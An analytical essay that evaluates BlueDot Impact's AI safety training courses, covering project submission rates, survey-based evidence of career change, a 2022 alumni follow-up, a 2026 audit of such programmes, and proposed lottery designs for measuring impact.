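BlueDot Impact seems to have had to relearn much of this. It describes its February 2023 projects, which focused more on things like career planning than on research, as "totally unstructured and not helpful", and only 17% of participants submitted one. It also calls that round the first to include projects, although the summer 2021 round had them.

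In March 2024 the submission rate rose to 36%. Jones thinks it helped to publish more details early and to have participants come up with ideas in the last week of discussions. BlueDot also offered small grants, typically about £200, for costs such as computing. Two of the prize-winning projects had grants. Another participant had feared that running AI models would cost thousands of pounds. Because the grants existed, they worked out the cost, found it was about £10, and paid it without applying for a grant.

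Attendance still fell, from 74% at the last discussion to 54% at the first project session and 39% at the last. BlueDot had just rearranged the groups so that people with similar projects could help one another. In 2021, Erwan had considered swapping people between groups halfway through the course. This might have doubled the number of contacts each person made, but Erwan leaned against it because the new groups would have to build rapport again and scheduling could be very difficult.

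BlueDot had both problems. One facilitator reported that the new groups were "much less engaged and had a much higher attrition rate", and Jones calls the reshuffle a mistake. The reshuffle probably wasn't the only cause of the decline, because some people skipped the sessions to work alone or meet their facilitator one-to-one.

In June 2024 BlueDot Impact kept the groups together, and 50% of participants submitted a project. The share of all participants who produced a high-quality project rose from 15% to 28%. BlueDot also credits templates for proposals and write-ups, weekly goals, clearer requirements for peer feedback and examples of good projects. It made all these changes at once, so how much each contributed is unknown. It also began hiring judges more formally that round, which makes the rise in quality less certain than the rise in submissions.

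Participants had been asking for feedback on their project proposals since 2021, and some in the June 2024 round worried that without it they couldn't tell whether their ideas were any good. BlueDot Impact tested feedback from its central team and found that it increased neither the number nor the quality of projects. The feedback may still have reassured people, but that is a weaker reason to spend so much staff time on it.

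Participants in June 2024 had about 20 hours for their projects, twice as long as in 2021, and some still found this too short for anything substantial. Several of the projects BlueDot suggested would have taken a beginner longer than that, so suggesting smaller ones might have helped more than adding hours.

BlueDot Impact now runs projects as a separate course, which largely settles Erwan's question about whether everyone should do one. The *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* offers 25 hours of project work, with a weekly one-hour check-in with about eight other participants and an AI safety expert. Graduates of the main course have priority, and applicants should be comfortable with coding unless they choose a written project. Past participants have reproduced published findings and fixed problems in research software. Because people apply to the sprint specifically to do a project, its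 completion rate wouldn't be comparable with the earlier submission rates.

The sprint has a showcase much like the one Erwan proposed. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Demo Day* advertises two- or three-minute talks on the best projects, after which the audience splits into smaller groups to question the presenters.

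## Judging whether the course worked

Erwan's evidence on whether the summer round did any good comes mainly from the post-programme survey, which 83 of the 168 participants (49%) had filled in by mid-November 2021. Dropouts account for only some of the missing responses. About 120 people had attended at least three quarters of the discussions, so at least roughly 37 of them didn't respond.

Those who did respond liked the course, giving it a promoter score of 8.51 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 1.30. The 15 facilitators who answered their own survey gave it 8.6. But Erwan asked how likely people were to recommend the course to someone already interested in learning about AI safety. In 2021 there was hardly anything else to recommend, so a course could score well on this question without teaching people much or changing their plans.

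Respondents also "overwhelmingly" judged the course to be 2 to 10 times more valuable than what they would otherwise have done with the time. Erwan doesn't say how many chose each multiple, and each answer depends heavily on what the respondent would have done instead. One would have had "a bit of extra downtime", while another would have spent a year or two reading technical papers now and then.

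Of the respondents, 42% were more worried about the risks from AI than before, 49% felt the same, 5% were less worried and 4% were unsure. Some of those who were more worried had learned of new ways things could go wrong, or had noticed how few people were working on the problem. Those who were less worried felt they understood the situation better and had seen how much researchers disagree. Erwan reports these figures as feedback and leaves them out of his assessment of impact. That seems right, because the readings mostly argued for concern and could have made people more worried whether or not the arguments were sound. A test of understanding would have been more informative, and Erwan hoped to add one to a later survey.

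### The rise in career intentions

The most important survey result is that respondents' average estimate of their chance of pursuing a career in AI safety rose from 57.5% before the course to 68.0% after it. That is a rise of 10.5 percentage points, or about 18% of the starting figure, though Erwan calls it a 10% increase.

Chance variation among respondents is unlikely to explain the rise. The published standard deviations are 25.7 points for the earlier likelihood and 22.3 for the later one. If all 83 people answered both questions, the standard error of the average change is:

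√(25.7² + 22.3² − 2r × 25.7 × 22.3) ÷ √83

Here r is the correlation between a person's two answers, which Erwan doesn't give. If the answers were unrelated (r = 0), the standard error would be 3.7 points and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3 to 18 points. But people who were keen before the course were probably keen afterwards too. With a correlation of 0.8, the interval would narrow to between 7 and 14 points, and it excludes zero in both cases.

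This calculation treats the respondents as a random sample of participants, which they weren't. If the 85 people who didn't respond hadn't changed their minds, the average rise across all 168 would be about 5 points. To cancel the rise, their likelihood would have had to fall by about 10 points on average. That seems unlikely, though some people probably stopped coming because they had decided the field wasn't for them.

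Judging the course by the average also means counting every fall as a failure. One respondent had casually considered a career in AI safety for five years and came away much more certain that it was wrong for them. That may have been a good use of seven weeks. Erwan thought many participants might do more good working on other problems, and wanted later rounds to make this clearer.

Facilitators also estimated that, on average, 1.5 people in each group were at least 80% likely to pursue a career in AI safety, which comes to about 50 people across the 33 groups. But only 15 of the 28 facilitators answered, and they were estimating participants' chances at the end of the course. Since participants who responded put their own chances at 57.5% before they started, many of the 50 were probably already heading for such a career.

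### Asking about the past after the course

Erwan asked for both likelihoods in a single survey after the course. He worried that applicants would overstate their interest to get a place, and that an inflated starting figure would hide a real rise. Nimon, Zigarmi and Allen (2011) likewise include self-presentation among the biases that affect ordinary pre-tests, which people answer before a programme begins.

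Evaluators call Erwan's method a retrospective pre-test. It can also help when a course changes the standard people judge themselves by, an effect known as response shift. Suppose an applicant who doesn't know what AI safety work involves puts their chance of working in the field at 70%. After the course, they say 60%, and realise that 40% would have been a fairer answer at the start. An ordinary before-and-after comparison shows a fall of 10 points, while the retrospective one shows a rise of 20. *Measuring Program Outcomes* (2000) found that ordinary comparisons underestimated a programme's effects when response shift occurred.

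However, the method relies on people remembering what they used to think. Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues asked 24 cancer patients to think aloud while rating their health and quality of life before radiotherapy (*Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, 2015). About six weeks later, the patients rated their current state and then rated their state before treatment again. In 102 of 162 retrospective answers, they were thinking of a different period than they had the first time or described their earlier condition differently. One man repeated the score he had just given for the present. The researchers concluded that the method may replace "one set of biases with another".

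Some of these biases would exaggerate a course's benefit. People who expect a course to change them may remember their starting point as lower than it was, and those who enjoyed it may want to please the organisers. Kelly, who reviewed research on the method, warns that low remembered starting scores are tempting for anyone who wants to show a strong effect.

The error may be small. In *Assessment of two different types of bias*, 83 medical students rated their abilities before and after a course, and afterwards also rated how able they had been at the start. Their average gain was 58.9% when measured from the ratings they gave before the course, and 62.2% when measured from the retrospective ones. Correcting for an error of the same proportion would reduce Erwan's 10.5 points to 9.9. But a student's grasp of acute bronchitis is more definite than a person's chance of changing career, so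 memory may have distorted the 2021 answers more.

Hill and Betz, in *Revisiting the Retrospective Pretest*, recommend ordinary pre-tests for measuring a programme's effects and retrospective ones for measuring how much people feel they have changed. By that standard, the 10.5 points mainly describe how respondents experienced the course. *Back to the future*, a later commentary on the method, adds that response shift doesn't always occur, so evaluators can't assume the retrospective figure is better.

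Erwan could have avoided much of the problem by asking people after they had been accepted but before the first meeting, when their answers could no longer affect whether they got in. Asking them again at the end, both about the present and about before the course, would have shown how much their memories differed from their original answers.

### Following up the 2022 round

BlueDot Impact acknowledged in its report on 2023 that its courses' impact depends on what alumni go on to do, but the report's evidence that students benefited was a set of testimonials. In 2024 it published much better evidence, a follow-up of the 342 people it had offered places in the 2022 round.

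BlueDot estimated from application forms and CVs that 18 participants were already working on AI safety when it accepted them. To find out what participants were doing two years later, it searched for each of them online and sent a survey in January 2024. It counted 123 working roughly full-time on AI safety, a net increase of 105.

This improves on the 2021 survey because BlueDot counted jobs instead of intentions and looked for everyone, including people who didn't answer the survey. But it used more sources for the second count than for the first, so the first count may have missed some people who were already in the field in 2022. BlueDot's staff also decided what counted as work on AI safety, and they had an obvious interest in finding it.

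The write-up gives 123 out of 342 as 37%, but the correct figure is 36%. More importantly, its main text credits the course with "most of the 20" people who had shown no earlier interest in such a career, while its conclusion counts all 20.

The difference affects how much the course cost for each worker it added. At roughly £440 a student, 342 places cost about £150,000.

| People counted as additional workers | Number | Cost per person |
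|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the net increase | 105 | £1,430 |
| Everyone with no earlier interest | 20 | £7,500 |
| A bare majority of those 20 | 11 | £13,700 |

The lowest cost assumes that nobody would have entered the field without the course, which is implausible for the 85 who already wanted to. BlueDot says the course helped them find suitable roles sooner and do more good in them, which could still be worth a lot. If each of them entered the field six months earlier because of the course, it would have added more than 40 years of work, though BlueDot gives no estimate of the time saved.

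Even the figure of 20 is uncertain. Some of these people had planned a different career, but others had done no career planning, and all of them had applied to a course on AI safety. The field was also growing quickly. ChatGPT came out between the two counts, and BlueDot says there are now far more opportunities for graduates. Some of the 20 might have taken one of those opportunities without the course.

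Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, an outside evaluation of a programme in which participants work on research projects, allows a rough comparison. In its survey, 4 of 24 respondents (17%) considered the camp pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. If the camp made no difference to anyone who didn't respond, the figure would be 4 of 249 (1.6%). Arb Research estimated 5 to 10%. BlueDot's 20 people are 6% of those it offered places, which is at least believable beside that estimate. Both figures rest largely on what participants said about themselves.

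### The 2026 audit and the replies to it

In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited 17 programmes that prepare people to work in the field, including BlueDot, and posted the results on the EA Forum. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group, or specified before a round began how it would measure success. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. The 2021 retrospective compares well with these programmes because it reported response numbers and standard deviations and included a warning about missing answers.

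The auditor singled out BlueDot Impact's claim, still on its website in November 2026, that "25% of our graduates land impactful roles within six months" of a course. BlueDot doesn't define an impactful role, say which graduates it counted or explain how it found out what roles they took.

The objection is fair, and the same web page gives another reason for doubt. BlueDot has more than 10,000 alumni, so a quarter of them would be more than 2,500 people. Yet according to the page's opening, only a few thousand people are working to make AI go well. Perhaps the 25% covers only recent graduates, or "impactful roles" includes many jobs outside AI safety, but the page doesn't make this clear. BlueDot could report the figure more clearly by giving a count, a total and a method, as the follow-up of the 2022 round did.

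The audit drew a long discussion. ML4Good, which runs AI safety training camps, published an impact assessment it had used only in a funding application, and said it would aim to add a comparison group for its next round. A staff member at MATS, a research fellowship, replied that the fellowship mainly tries to get strong people into the field faster, though he said many alumni would not have been hired without it. He added that Coefficient Giving, a large funder, had studied the effects of MATS in detail but never shared the results.

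In an analysis of its alumni survey, MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni are more likely to respond, and it treats their reports of the fellowship's influence as an upper bound.

*The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, is more confident. The grantmaker cites the funder's surveys and many conversations with people working on AI risk, which suggest that earlier programmes had large and predictable effects on them. These people know a lot about their own careers, but asking only those who entered the field leaves out people who took a course and did something else. It also can't show how many would have entered the field without a course.

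Bernardi wrote in 2024 that people take a course because they are already interested, so its organisers will never know which later steps it caused. This is true for any one person, but organisers can estimate the average effect on a large group if they have a good comparison.

### How to find out

BlueDot could start with the 108 applicants in its records who didn't get an offer in 2022, and look them up as it did the participants. The rejected applicants were probably weaker on average, so this comparison would make the course look more effective than it was. But if they had entered the field at nearly the same rate as the participants, BlueDot would have good reason to worry that the course had little effect.

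The auditor recommends a more precise version called a regression discontinuity design. When reviewers score applicants and accept everyone above a cut-off, those just above and just below it should be very similar. A sudden jump in later career outcomes at the cut-off would suggest that the programme made a difference. The method can use old applications if the organisers have a legal basis for reusing people's data. It needs many applicants near the cut-off, so most programmes would have to pool their results.

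The most convincing test would be a lottery:

1. Reviewers accept the clearly strong applicants and reject the clearly unsuitable ones.
2. They offer places at random to half of the borderline applicants, having told everyone in advance that they might do so.
3. Before anyone sees the results, the organisers publish their definition of success, such as working full-time on AI safety 18 months later.
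4. Someone who doesn't know who won a place looks up everybody in the lottery, including winners who dropped out.

The smaller the course's effect, the more people the organisers would need to detect it. Suppose 20% of borderline applicants would enter the field without the course. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 35% at the usual 5% significance level, the organisers would need about 135 people in each half of the lottery. Detecting a rise to 26%, close to the effect implied by BlueDot's 20 people, would take about 770 in each half. EA Cambridge couldn't have done this in 2021, when it had fewer than 270 applicants. BlueDot could do it by combining several rounds, since it had received more than 1,000 applications in a single round by 2024.

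The MATS staff member objected to random admission because the experts who volunteer to supervise its fellows insist on choosing the best. He also thought there was too little time before AGI to risk picking worse people. The objection about supervisors hardly applies to an introductory course, whose facilitators don't choose their groups. The objection about time is weaker for borderline applicants than for strong ones, because reviewers can barely tell borderline applicants apart. BlueDot's ratings in March 2024 barely predicted how participants would do, so it would probably lose very little by choosing at random among similar applicants.

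Some commenters pointed out that a few exceptional people may account for most of a programme's benefit, and that a study of borderline applicants would miss them. The auditor answered that exceptional people are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points are plausible. BlueDot could use a lottery to learn whether to add places, but that wouldn't settle how much the course helps its best participants.

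Applicants who lost the lottery could still read the curriculum online or join another course, so the lottery would measure the benefit of a place over the next best option. A funder needs to know this benefit when deciding whether to pay for more places.

None of these designs shows whether the field gains a worker overall. If a graduate gets a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have taken, the course has changed who does the work without increasing the number of people doing it. This was a real possibility in 2021, when Erwan described jobs in AI safety as limited. The auditor suggests asking employers, when they hire someone, who the other finalists were and what they would have done if the successful candidate had never applied.
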